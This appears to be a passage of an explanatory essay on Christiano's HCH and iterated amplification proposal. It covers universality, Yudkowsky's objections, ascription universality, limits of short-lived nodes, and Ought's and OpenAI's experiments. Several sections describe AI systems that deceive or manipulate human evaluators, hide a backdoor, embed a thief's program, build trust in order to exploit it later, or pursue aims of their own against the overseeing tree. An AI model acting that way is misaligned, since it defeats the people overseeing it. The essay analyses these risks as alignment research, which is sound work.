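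Proving the theorem is also a weak test of reasoning universality, because the mechanical search through strings would find a proof too, given formal axioms. Zhu's figure of 2 billion years is interesting mainly because it is so much shorter than the time that search would take.

The calculation doesn't account for limited context. Zhu imagines one person who thinks for 2 billion years and remembers what they have learned. Ten-minute nodes would need about 100 trillion sessions to cover the same period, and each session would start afresh. An able person might be above the threshold with a lifetime to think but below it with only ten minutes. The calculation therefore applies to HCH only if short sessions can add up to a year's progress.

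### A core for reasoning

Christiano connected universality to small contexts by considering a person who can answer only the billion most common questions. If enough copies of this person could reason arbitrarily well, those questions would form what he calls a simple "core" for reasoning. A lookup table of the person's answers, used enough times, could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

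The core would mostly contain general reasoning steps. It wouldn't need much knowledge of the world, because the system could get facts from outside. For example, one row might hold the answer to "What would be evidence against [a]?", where [a] is an unopened pointer to some claim. Another might hold the answer to "[a] failed because of [b]. What should we try next?" The hope is that a limited set of these steps is enough if a tree can combine them without limit.

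Christiano points out that some core must exist if people are universal at all. We can include in it every question that a person could put into words in a lifetime.

That core would be enormous. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 7 billion words, or 35 billion bits at five bits per word. If a table had a row for every possible text of that length, the number of rows would have about ten billion digits. By comparison, the contexts that Christiano hoped to make secure hold between 27 and 100 bits.

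A node can ignore any context it doesn't need, so any context larger than a sufficient one is also sufficient. So if people are universal, there is a smallest sufficient context, and Christiano's existence argument shows only that it is no larger than a lifetime. At that size, a single node covers an entire human life, and the tree may not divide up the thinking at all. Someone who believes that universality needs an implausibly large context can accept the argument without changing their mind.

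Results about what HCH can compute don't show that it can reason about every subject. If reasoning is a kind of computation, a tree with a table of 200 rows could reason as well as anything can by running the right program, but someone would have to write that program first. They could even hide it in a larger table, since 10^8 rows with 27-bit answers hold 2.7 billion bits, or about 340 megabytes, which is enough for a large piece of software. Christiano's proposal is interesting only if people can fill in the table by answering each question sensibly, without already knowing how to build a mind.

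He thought finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence. He recommended the problem to researchers interested in the philosophy of AI, especially the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He expected a core to automate the process by which people work out answers to philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational choice is correct, rather than to contain the answers itself. He also allowed for a messy core that a model learns from people and nobody fully understands.

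### A network that stops improving

Yudkowsky doubts that repeated amplification leads to unlimited ability. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagines a neural network that plays Go and can work on a position for any number of rounds, starting each round from the state it reached in the last. Its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs.

A naive amplifier trains a second network to predict the state that the original network reaches after 100 rounds. It then runs the original network from that state for another 200 rounds, trains a network to predict the result, and so on. Each round of training saves a lot of time. But if the original network stops improving after 250 rounds, the amplified version will stop improving at the same level, because it only predicts where the original would have ended up.

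AlphaGo can learn from who won, but Yudkowsky's network has only its own estimate of how well it is doing, and the same is true of a tree of people on most questions. He concludes that amplification works only if the starting agent could itself become very smart by running for long enough.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He added that this applies even to people who have only a short time.

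For small contexts, the argument depends mostly on that addition. The history of science is some evidence that people make progress when they have centuries to think, though scientists could also do experiments. It is much weaker evidence that people with no memory of earlier work could do the same.

Christiano had himself constructed a case in which more time helps but more copies don't. Suppose a woman's brain contains a random function of binary strings. You read her a string at one digit per second, and at the end she answers 0 or 1. Nobody can find out her answer in any other way. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a tree of her copies that each live for one day can't find her answer for a string of 100,000 digits. If she lived for two days, she would have time to hear the whole string and answer.

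In this example the tree can run any program, but no program helps. Christiano calls this kind of barrier an obstruction, meaning a line between weaker and stronger behaviour that amplification can't cross. How much an obstruction matters depends on what information is missing. We could do without the woman's random digits, but we might want her considered opinion of a long argument.

Yudkowsky found the prospect of a civilisation of long-lived Christianos fairly reassuring. But he thought the people in the tree would live for only a day and start out less able than an average human. He wasn't sure whether people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, and he doubted even more that they could invent a technical method such as Hessian-free optimisation, which people once used to train neural networks.

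At Zhu's conversion rate, going from an IQ of 120 to 90 would multiply the time needed by 1,000. This assumes that someone with an IQ of 90 is above the threshold, which is part of what the two men disagree about. The one-day limit may be the greater handicap. Societies of people with ordinary abilities have adopted and improved the wheel, but their members had years to learn what earlier generations knew.

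Christiano replied that they could run the experiment. He thought a tree could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation, though developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Before testing anything, he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely which tasks he expected a tree to fail at. He saw their disagreement as being about how far people can break down intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

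### Programs that the nodes don't understand

Even if a tree solved a hard problem, it might do so by running a program that none of its nodes understood. Yudkowsky calls such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and the people in it are Wei Dai's human transistors. Yudkowsky worries that their good intentions have no effect on what the tree does.

The tree is named after a thought experiment in which a person shuffles slips of Chinese without understanding them. That person can't order a dish they like, because they don't know when the conversation is about restaurants. Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions likewise apply only to things the agent understands.

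Suppose a billion honest people run a program that manages a pension fund, and the program sends some of the money to its author. The person who carries out the crucial step sees that the machine is in state 3 and reading symbol 5, looks up the rule, and writes symbol 2. Yudkowsky notes that letting people depart from the rules when they see fit wouldn't help. They can't tell a step in a theft from a step in ordinary bookkeeping.

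Computational universality is therefore a weak defence of HCH. Whatever task a critic names, a supporter can reply that the tree could run a program that does it. But if that program is an advanced AI, someone has to make the AI safe first, and the tree adds nothing. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu lists as one of the most important open problems in Christiano's plan whether people can safely break down every task we care about without building an AI out of people acting as transistors.

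Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system must be safe because its parts are. He thinks systems turn against their users because some optimisation process inside them favours harmful behaviour. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and then repeat.

A tree could write an advertisement in two ways. In one, nodes ask what the product does and who might need it, then use the answers to write a few sentences. In the other, nodes generate a million advertisements and keep the one that another node finds most persuasive. The second method favours anything that persuades that node, including false claims and emotional manipulation, even though none of the nodes intends to deceive anyone.

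Yudkowsky describes an extreme case of this, in which a very large tree might in effect breed solutions by selecting whatever its members approve of. If that process became much smarter than people with an IQ of 90, he would expect it to find ways to manipulate them into approving. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if it can't add capability without such optimisation.

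A tree can also go wrong when agents pass down a goal without the reason for it. In Zhu's example, a user wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents decides that YouTube needs more views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the view count by counting each view three times.

Christiano hopes to guard against such distortions by preserving caution at every level of the tree. An agent that isn't sure what the user would approve of should ask the level above, which can ask the user if necessary. A node that has to pick the most persuasive of a million advertisements may well see a reason to ask, but a node that sees only a machine state and a symbol has none. Caution therefore helps more when nodes can see what their work is for, but Christiano's other security measures require them to see as little as possible.

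### Knowing what a computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what a tree would need beyond the ability to run programs. He asked for a question-answering system that is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. If we could reasonably credit such a computation with knowing something, we should be able to learn it by asking the system. He called this property ascription universality and considered the definition preliminary.

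Suppose a program C designs computers, and one of its designs contains a backdoor that would let an attacker take control. A tree of human transistors that runs C step by step will produce the same design. To be universal, the tree must also tell us about the backdoor when we ask whether the design is safe.

The definition needs a way to decide what each system believes. We take the tree's answers to our questions as its beliefs. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. If C plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good for Black. If C outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, we can credit C with knowing that the number is prime. A method isn't reasonable if it does the hard work itself, but Christiano doesn't define this precisely.

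We also need a way to compare beliefs. Christiano doesn't require the tree to be more accurate on every question, because even a foolish guess is sometimes right. Instead, he asks whom an observer would trust. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the tree's and 𝔼² for those we ascribe to C. The tree dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

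𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In other words, whatever the observer learns about what the tree and C believe, her estimate of X is the one she expects the tree to give. Let X be 1 if the design has a working backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she learns that the tree puts the probability of a backdoor at 2%, while C's choices make sense only if C puts it at 98%. If the tree dominates C, her estimate is 2%. If the people in the tree had never studied computers, most observers would trust C over the tree, so the tree wouldn't be universal for them.

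No single tree can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the tree's budget grow with the computation. He would like a tree with a budget of kn operations to dominate one with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1, at least for a version of HCH that can use perfect optimisation. If k were 10, a tree with 10 billion operations could give us all the knowledge contained in a tree with 1 billion.

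He sketches how this might work for a program that C has selected because it predicts past events well. Suppose the program reasons from the rules of poker and the assumption that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the same reasoning, see how well the assumption explains the past games, and conclude that it is probably true. It can then accept the program's other conclusions about Bob for the same reason.

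A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder to deal with. If Alice and Bob are in the room, we might credit the program with knowing a lot about them, but HCH would have to work out which patterns of atoms correspond to Alice. Christiano worried most about programs that work by methods alien to us. He was tentatively optimistic about achieving universality, but did not prove that HCH has it.

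In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger describes a problem with the definition. If we copied a deceptive AI's answer to every possible input into a lookup table, the table would be just as harmful as the AI, but it would contain no reasoning to which we could ascribe hidden beliefs. If we only look for such reasoning, we might conclude that the table is safe. Hubinger thinks that distillation could produce something like this in practice, when a powerful system trains another one. The reply in the comments was that we should apply the definition to the process that produced the table. For a core made of recorded human answers, this would mean examining how the designers collected them.

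Small contexts also make the definition harder to meet. For security, Christiano wants to restrict the people at HCH's nodes to a small set of inputs, but the set must still be rich enough for universality. Like the translators who saw only fragments, these people can't use any knowledge that depends on larger inputs. If an observer has that knowledge, the tree fails the definition. One reader pointed out that a single private fact, such as a random number the observer has just thought of, is enough to make it fail.

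Christiano gets around this by judging the tree from the point of view of an observer with similar restrictions, then arguing that this point of view is good enough for us to feel safe. He admitted that this risks begging the question, but thought it would probably work. When a reader asked why anyone should trust a less informed point of view than their own, Christiano replied with a comparison. Suppose someone convinced you that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical accident that you could have foreseen, but he thought you should be fairly happy with this assurance overall. However, a person who can read only a few words at a time lacks much more than a knowledge of chemistry.

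## Can knowledge that takes longer to learn than a node lasts be spread across nodes?

Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that a tree of short-lived people could never do. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky responded by imagining clever people who have learned only arithmetic. Each works for at most one day in total, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, without simply running an advanced AI program step by step.

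Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The adjustments work better if they account for curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes in each direction. For a network with a million weights, the table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries, so Hessian-free optimisation computes the table's effect on one direction at a time without writing the table out.

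Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, in the way that you can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration. He also thought that even if a good metaphor existed, people who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Carrying out the method is much easier than inventing it. Suppose the error depends on two weights, x and y, and equals x² + 2xy + 3y². Its slopes are 2x + 2y and 2x + 6y, and its Hessian contains 2, 2, 2 and 6. To find how the slopes change in the direction (1, 2), you can subtract the slopes at (0, 0) from those at (1, 2), which gives (6, 14) without using the Hessian. For a more complicated error, you have to take a tiny step and scale up the result, but with a million weights you still need only two lists of a million numbers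 instead of a Hessian of a trillion.

Someone who learned algebra this morning can do that subtraction, but to think of doing it, they would have to realise that a training method needs only these differences. That requires knowing how such methods use curvature.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to split even this kind of task into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. He expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

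### A week or ten minutes

In the comments, a critic of the proposal considered the different problem of copying a human mind into a computer and running it 10,000 times faster. The critic thought solving it would take the equivalent of at least a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, who would have to build up new knowledge and draw further conclusions from it.

Christiano asked whether the commenter believed that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. He could imagine believing this about problems that need unusual creativity, or about nodes that see fewer than 100 bits, but he couldn't see why it would be true of copying minds. Different people can consider different approaches, check different constraints, and compare a hypothesis with different observations.

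The commenter agreed about the weeks, and even found it plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could safely reproduce any intellectual progress that people can make. But they doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do the same, and didn't think ten million of them could replace one scientist with a week.

Together, the short-lived scientists have plenty of time. Their ten million ten-minute sessions come to about 1.7 million hours, roughly 40,000 times the 40-hour working week of the person they are supposed to replace. The commenter worried about whether any one scientist could learn everything the tree had discovered so far and still have time to add to it. They guessed that a day or two would be enough for a scientist to learn a well-prepared summary of decades or even centuries of work. Nobody could do that in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have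 to exist only in the arrangement of people who didn't understand it. The commenter wasn't sure that ten minutes was too short, but was more confident that two minutes was.

### Time spent catching up

Another commenter attributed the difficulty to "wide" state. The state of a search includes where the searcher is, where they have already looked, and what they concluded about where to look next. In some methods, all of this fits in a compact record. For the simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan under limits such as a factory's supplies, it fits in one table of numbers that one person can update once and hand to the next. The commenter suspected that creative work in science and engineering has much more state, and that it doesn't compress well. A scientist might spend the whole week absorbing what came before, and then be replaced by another who does the same.

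If a node lasts L days and needs d days to catch up, it has (L − d)/L of its time left for new work, and no time left once d reaches L.

| Each node lasts | Time left if catching up takes one day | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working year (250 days) | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98% |
| A working week (5 days) | 80% | 60% | None |
| One day | None | None | None |

Where the table shows no time left, each node runs out of time before adding anything, so a trillion nodes make no more progress than ten. If every node has to catch up on everything, extra computation doesn't remove this limit on what the tree can do.

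Catching up also takes longer as discoveries accumulate. The critic who doubted the ten-minute scientists compared them to alchemists from a Slate Star Codex post, almost certainly the short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (Alexander, 2017), in which the narrator learns how the length of a life can limit a craft.

*On Equivalence of Supergoals*, a reply that disputes the story's central idea, quotes the story's arithmetic. The first student has no teacher, does research for 70 years and writes a book. The second learns all of this in 7 years, does 63 years of research, and leaves a book containing 133 years' worth of research. The third needs 13.3 years to read that book. The story gives him 66.7 years for his own research, but only 56.7 of his 70 remain, so he finishes with about 190 years' worth.

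If Kₙ is the total after n students, then

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ + 70 − Kₙ/10.

The total approaches 700 years but never passes it, because reading 700 years of research would take a student's entire 70 years. In general, if people learn r times as fast as they discover, a chain of them can accumulate at most r working lives of research. The next table applies this to shorter lives, with a working year of 2,000 hours.

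| Each person works for | Most the chain can accumulate if r = 10 | r needed to accumulate a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 700 years | One person can do it alone |
| A week | 10 weeks | More than 50 |
| A day | 10 days | More than 250 |
| Ten minutes | 100 minutes | More than 12,000 |

These figures cast doubt on the line between a week and ten minutes. If a scientist can learn a century of work in two days, as the commenter's guess allows, then r is about 12,500. At that rate, a chain of ten-minute people could accumulate slightly more than a year's work, though the last of them would spend nearly all of their ten minutes reading.

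The commenter's line holds only if some ideas take hours to grasp however well someone explains them. Calculus seems to be one, since nobody has found an explanation that lets a beginner use it after ten minutes. Alexander's story gives a more hopeful example, the flying buttress, which takes perhaps a century to invent but only weeks to learn. Weeks are still much longer than ten minutes, though, and the people learning are already architects.

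### Knowledge that people can use in parts

The alchemists' limit assumes that each student must learn everything before adding anything. With pointers, a node can leave most of the earlier work unread. Suppose a tree has produced 1,000 results that each take six minutes to understand. Reading them all would take 100 hours, which is more time than a scientist with one week has. But if the next step depends on only five results, and the scientist's question contains pointers to them, catching up takes half an hour.

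A ten-minute node that needs one result can read it in six minutes and has four left to work. If its step depends on seeing how two results fit together, reading them takes 12 minutes, so the node runs out of time before it can start the step. Pointers therefore reduce d when people can use the knowledge one piece at a time, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

In reply to the argument about wide state, Christiano said that the tree can pass state around by distributing it over many agents. He said that whether this works was an open question, and the one he wanted to settle. The tree can certainly store state this way, because a message with pointers can lead to notes of any size, but combining the notes is harder.

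In one proposed theory, reality is the only thing that satisfies both constraint A and constraint B, and a different person represents each constraint. Suppose a patient has odd blood tests and a rash. Some nodes can tell whether a disease would explain the blood tests, and others can tell whether it would explain the rash. If there are 1,000 possible diseases, asking both questions about each one takes 2,000 yes-or-no questions and finds every disease that explains both symptoms, and no node has to understand more than one of the two fields.

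The method takes more work when the patient has two diseases and each explains part of the evidence. The tree then has 499,500 pairs to consider, or about 166 million combinations with three diseases. A doctor trained in both fields might remember that the usual drug for one disease hides the symptoms of the other, and think of the right pair immediately. The tree can reach the same diagnosis, so splitting the knowledge so far only adds work. But somebody in the tree has to suggest looking at pairs and ask whether drugs can hide symptoms.

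Christiano asked his critic to name a kind of scientific understanding that a long-lived person could use to answer questions, but that many short-lived people could not divide among themselves and use to answer the same questions.

### Calculus by rule

Yudkowsky once suggested calculus as an example. Christiano replied that anything people can formalise can be distributed quite easily. In his view, intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach conclusions that would take longer to reach by following formal rules, and a tree of nodes can make up for that slowness.

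Differentiation, the part of calculus that finds slopes, fits this description. A node asked to differentiate x² sin x sees only "[red] times [blue]". It needs one rule: the derivative is [red] times the derivative of [blue], plus [blue] times the derivative of [red]. It asks one copy about each part, gets back 2x and cos x, and can reply "x² cos x + 2x sin x". A short list of such rules covers every function in a first course, and a node can apply one of them in a minute without learning the others.

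Integration, the reverse of differentiation, depends more on intuition. A practised student asked to integrate x·e^(x²) notices that x is half the derivative of x² and writes down ½e^(x²). A node without this practice has to try one technique after another. With ten possible moves at each stage, it may have to try a million sequences for a six-stage problem and 10^20 for a 20-stage one. Other nodes can check any proposed answer by differentiating it, so here the missing intuition only makes the search slower, as Christiano said, though 10^20 attempts would take a very long time.

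His argument assumes that somebody has already written the rules, and a tree can't distribute a formal theory that doesn't exist yet. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the seventeenth century, but mathematicians didn't give it rigorous foundations until the nineteenth. In between, good mathematicians reasoned with infinitely small quantities and mostly knew when to stop trusting them, without an exact rule for it.

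Yudkowsky's people are in this earlier position. If they had textbooks, they could look up each rule of calculus as needed, and might eventually run Hessian-free optimisation correctly. But Yudkowsky asked how they would invent it, which requires first deciding what to formalise.

### A judgement without rules

An inventor needs a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. After years of watching other projects succeed or fail, experienced researchers can often tell that a project is promising before they can say why. This ability is a good test of Christiano's replies because it has no formal definition.

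A tree could store records of 10,000 old projects and have a separate node compare each one with the new proposal. At ten minutes a comparison, this would take about 1,700 hours in total, which is feasible. But each node has to decide whether the two projects are alike in the respects that matter. Knowing which respects matter is most of what an experienced researcher has learned, and distributing the records doesn't give the nodes that knowledge. For example, an old project may share the proposal's subject, method and budget, but have failed because of an assumption that the proposal doesn't make.

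As with translation, Christiano would let the tree lose the skill and learn it again from outside. He cares whether a person who had never trained for the task could still reason about anything, given enough help. To relearn research judgement, the tree would need records of what the researcher saw. But people seldom write up their failures, and when they do, they may leave out whatever made an observer uneasy.

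The tree could also manage without the judgement by pursuing every idea. If each project involves ten successive choices among ten options, there are ten billion ways to carry it out. If nodes can recognise a solution, such as a faster training method that they can test, the tree will eventually find one that works, so losing the judgement again only means more computation. But some questions, such as which approach to ethics is more promising, have no final test, so the tree still needs some way to make the judgement itself, however many attempts it makes.

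### Search in place of insight

Christiano offered a similar answer for creative leaps that nobody can break down. Copies of the person suggest solutions, perhaps at random, and other nodes evaluate the suggestions.

How well knowledge can be spread across nodes depends on whether the nodes can recognise partial progress. Suppose a discovery takes ten leaps, and a person makes each one in 1 out of 1,000 attempts. If the nodes can recognise each leap, they can keep it and look for the next, so they need about 10,000 attempts in all. If they can recognise only the finished discovery, all ten leaps must happen in the same attempt, which occurs about once in 10^30 attempts.

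The commenter who described wide state doubted that a tree could always divide up the search. The nodes must look in different places and together cover every possibility, which is hard to arrange when a solution consists of continuous quantities. Christiano replied that the nodes can pick at random. This works for a finite list. If one item in a million is right, random guessing takes a million attempts on average, about twice as many as going through the list in order. It also works for continuous quantities as long as near misses are good enough, but the number of attempts can be enormous. If a design has 100 measurements and each must fall within a particular tenth of its range, random guessing takes 10^100 attempts on average.

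The commenter also worried that a blind search would propose everything, including dangerous ideas that a person searching thoughtfully can avoid from the start. Christiano accepted that his method only turns the problem of finding a good solution into one of evaluating solutions securely. A large search may find a proposal that wins approval by misleading the nodes that judge it.

This risk grows with the size of the search. Suppose one proposal in 10^12 would deceive the evaluators. A search of 10,000 proposals has about a 1 in 100 million chance of including one. A search of 10^30 would include about 10^18 of them, along with perhaps one real discovery, and the evaluators might well prefer a fake. Losing an insight can therefore make the tree's answer wrong, as well as increase the computation it needs, because the tree has to search more proposals without it.

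Christiano pointed out that the evaluation can use far more nodes than the search. He thought the most interesting question was whether nodes that each see very little can divide the work of evaluating a proposal. He also considered a search for theories, which might turn up a program that predicts events well but has its own aims. Such a program has to reason about how to work against the tree, and nodes can find that reasoning if they can break it down.

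He argued that this check wouldn't lead to an endless series of equally hard checks. To follow the program's thinking, the nodes need to repeat only the searches the program runs internally, which are easier than the search that found the program. This argument depends on the nodes being able to follow the program even when it thinks in a way that no person does.

### Ramanujan's houses

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu considers an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for his sudden insights, used them to reach nearly 3,900 results, almost all of which later mathematicians have proved correct. If HCH has ascription universality, it should be better informed than this AI about anything the AI knows. Zhu agrees that people can verify Ramanujan's results by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, but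 sees no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led him to those results.

Zhu's example is a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers before house x add up to the same total as those after it, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (fractions nested endlessly inside one another), which solved the puzzle for every possible length of street.

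A tree can answer the original question without any insight. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so nodes can try each of the 451 possible values of n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only n = 288 works, and it gives x = 204.

To find the general solution, we can multiply both sides by 8 and rearrange to get (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. This is a Pell equation, and its solutions come from the fractions that approximate the square root of 2. The first is 1/1, and each fraction a/b is followed by (a + 2b)/(a + b).

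| Fraction | Houses on the street, n | The house, x |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |

The fractions between these, such as 7/5, don't solve the equation. Ten-minute nodes could do every calculation here, but they would also have to think of multiplying by 8 and recognise the result.

One reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that accounts of Ramanujan's insights are exaggerated. The reader argued that an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute, and would then think of continued fractions almost immediately. The reader also cited Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, and who believes Ramanujan worked out every step. In a well-known story, Ramanujan remarks from his hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest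 number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1 + 1,728 and 729 + 1,000). Berndt says Ramanujan had written this in a notebook years earlier. The reader concluded that anything able to imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan too.

This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but no easier for short-lived nodes to imitate. The reader attributes such quick recognition to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. Each node has a single ten-minute session, and a thousand hours is 6,000 of those. The tree would have to replace what a person learns in that time with an index of known equations or a search. Either could work for Pell's equation because mathematicians named and catalogued it long ago, but Ramanujan's original ideas weren't in any catalogue.

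HCH might also accept the AI's conclusions without sharing its intuition. If nearly all of 3,900 claims have turned out to be true, that is a good reason to believe the next one. But an AI that would later exploit this trust could build up the same record, so HCH would also need some information about how the AI works.

Another reader suggested that HCH could plausibly take the AI apart, learn why its methods succeed, and then reason the same way, but doubted that it could do so within kn operations, the budget Christiano allows for matching a program that uses n. Understanding a tangled program may take far more than a fixed multiple of the work of running it. If understanding takes n² operations, a program that uses 10^9 would require 10^18, and with k = 10 the tree has only 10^10. The tree might even have to develop a new theory first, for example of how confident to be in unproved mathematical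 statements.

The reader objects only to how much computation HCH would need, while Zhu doubts that explicit steps can reproduce the intuition at all. But Christiano's definition limits computation, so HCH could eventually understand every program and still fail to meet the definition. Someone else proposed a weaker standard, in which the tree treats any program it can't understand within kn steps as suspect. The tree would then reject an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan if understanding it took too long, even if everything the AI had proved was true.

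## What have experiments with small-context workers shown?

Workers who each see a small piece of a task have done well when the piece came with everything they needed. They have done worse when they had to work out what the pieces were, or when they had to know how their piece related to the others. The experiments with people are few and small. Experiments with language models are larger, but many of the models can read far more at once than a node in HCH would.

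### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Ought asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a short program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen neither. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could check.

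The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. Many problems therefore got no more time than a single person would have needed, and some of that time went on handovers.

The relay limited the players' time but let them open all the earlier notes and code, which they couldn't always read. One player described receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and said that in a few cases just reading the notes took the whole turn. In those cases, catching up takes as long as a node lasts, so extra nodes add nothing. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

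In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving it. Their program contained a one-line mistake that no one found. To find it, a player had to understand both what the problem required and what the code did, and ten minutes wasn't enough. On another problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. On a third, they quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

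Some players adapted to the format by marking which notes the next person could skip, or by spending their turn tidying the document and listing next steps. In at least one document, players suggested reserving some turns for tidying and listing next steps, but Ought didn't test whether that would have helped.

### Do companies already show that this fails?

In 2022 a critic who had worked at several startups argued that the result was predictable, because companies are still bad at dividing difficult intellectual work into small independent pieces, even though they could make a lot of money by doing it. For example, the critic expected a business owner and a lawyer to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a lawyer, because the owner doesn't know enough about contract law and the lawyer doesn't know enough about what the contract should achieve.

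The critic also reported that, according to one participant in the relay, people kept repeating earlier work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. If so, some of the four successes are not examples of divided work. In at least one success, though, the players did build on what others had done.

A defender of HCH replied that they had also predicted the result. Before anyone played, they had guessed that one of the harder problems would take over 50 times as long by relay as it would take one person, or more than 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. They thought 45-minute problems were much more feasible, and they would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Since they had expected ten-minute turns to fail, the result gave them little reason to change their mind about longer ones.

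The defender also pointed out that a company has to train each employee separately, while HCH uses one person many times. So HCH's designers can spend years developing a way of working and teach it only once. The critic accepted this, but said that if HCH depends on such preparation, its supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

Copies of one person would also share the same goals, whereas employees compete for credit and promotion. The critic doubted that this would help much, because startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing had still struggled to coordinate. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week during the Covid pandemic negotiating which activities were safe enough. They eventually agreed on a price for each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves. They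 had always agreed on the goal but hadn't known how much each activity mattered to the others. The price replaced a long conversation with one number. Nodes with small contexts need someone to invent similarly compact messages for them.

Other defenders argued that HCH has enough labour to waste some. The root could pass the whole question to many teams that try different approaches, and have further teams criticise their work. The critic replied that this only helps if people know what to check. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake could ask someone else to judge, but may be no better at choosing a good judge.

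One engineer recalled that the ten people on a design team had to keep explaining their work to each other to maintain a shared understanding. The best solution to a laser problem might be to change an algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised what the customer really needed. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

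The relay can't settle this dispute. Most of its players were inexperienced and worked on only a few problems, and Ought didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone. The players also formed a chain, while HCH is a tree in which each node can ask for exactly the help it needs. A better test would train a team for months, give it problems that take one person several weeks, and limit each member to short turns. The relay does suggest that capable people don't divide problems well without practice.

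The evidence from companies covers far more work, but it is about employees who can stay for years. Companies therefore have little reason to find out what they could achieve with people who forget everything after ten minutes. Their failures show that dividing work is hard even with long-term staff, which should lower our expectations for short-lived nodes. But these failures don't show what nodes could do after preparation that no company would pay for.

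### Single steps and single chapters

Ought also tried a narrower task, in which people only had to judge arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants exposed some false claims by noticing an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps.

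Suppose a step states that a reviewer who calls a film "gloriously stupid" is recommending it. Someone who has read the whole review can tell from its tone whether that's true, but someone who sees only the step has to guess. Clearer rules for writing arguments, such as requiring each step to quote the sentences around a phrase, might remove some of these cases.

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, divided up a much longer task when they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then combined groups of summaries into shorter ones until a single summary remained. A person could check each step without reading the book, so training required much less human time. The model also received summaries of the preceding text to preserve some continuity.

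People who had read the books rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, roughly the quality of a typical summary by a person, and about 15% scored five. The model's summaries usually included important events but often read like a list, with little sense of how one event led to another.

The researchers suggested that dividing the task might be partly responsible, because a detail can become important only later in the book. In a mystery, for example, the gardener might limp in chapter 2, and the detective might find uneven footprints in chapter 30. A worker who summarises chapter 2 has no reason to mention the limp, so the worker who reads chapter 30 can't connect it to the footprints.

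A tree with pointers could recover a lost detail such as a character's limp. The worker on chapter 30 could ask whether any character limps, and other workers could search the earlier chapters again. OpenAI's procedure had no such step, and GPT-3 was much weaker than current models. The poor coherence is therefore stronger evidence against summarising in one fixed order than against small contexts in general.

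### Finding pairs across a whole text

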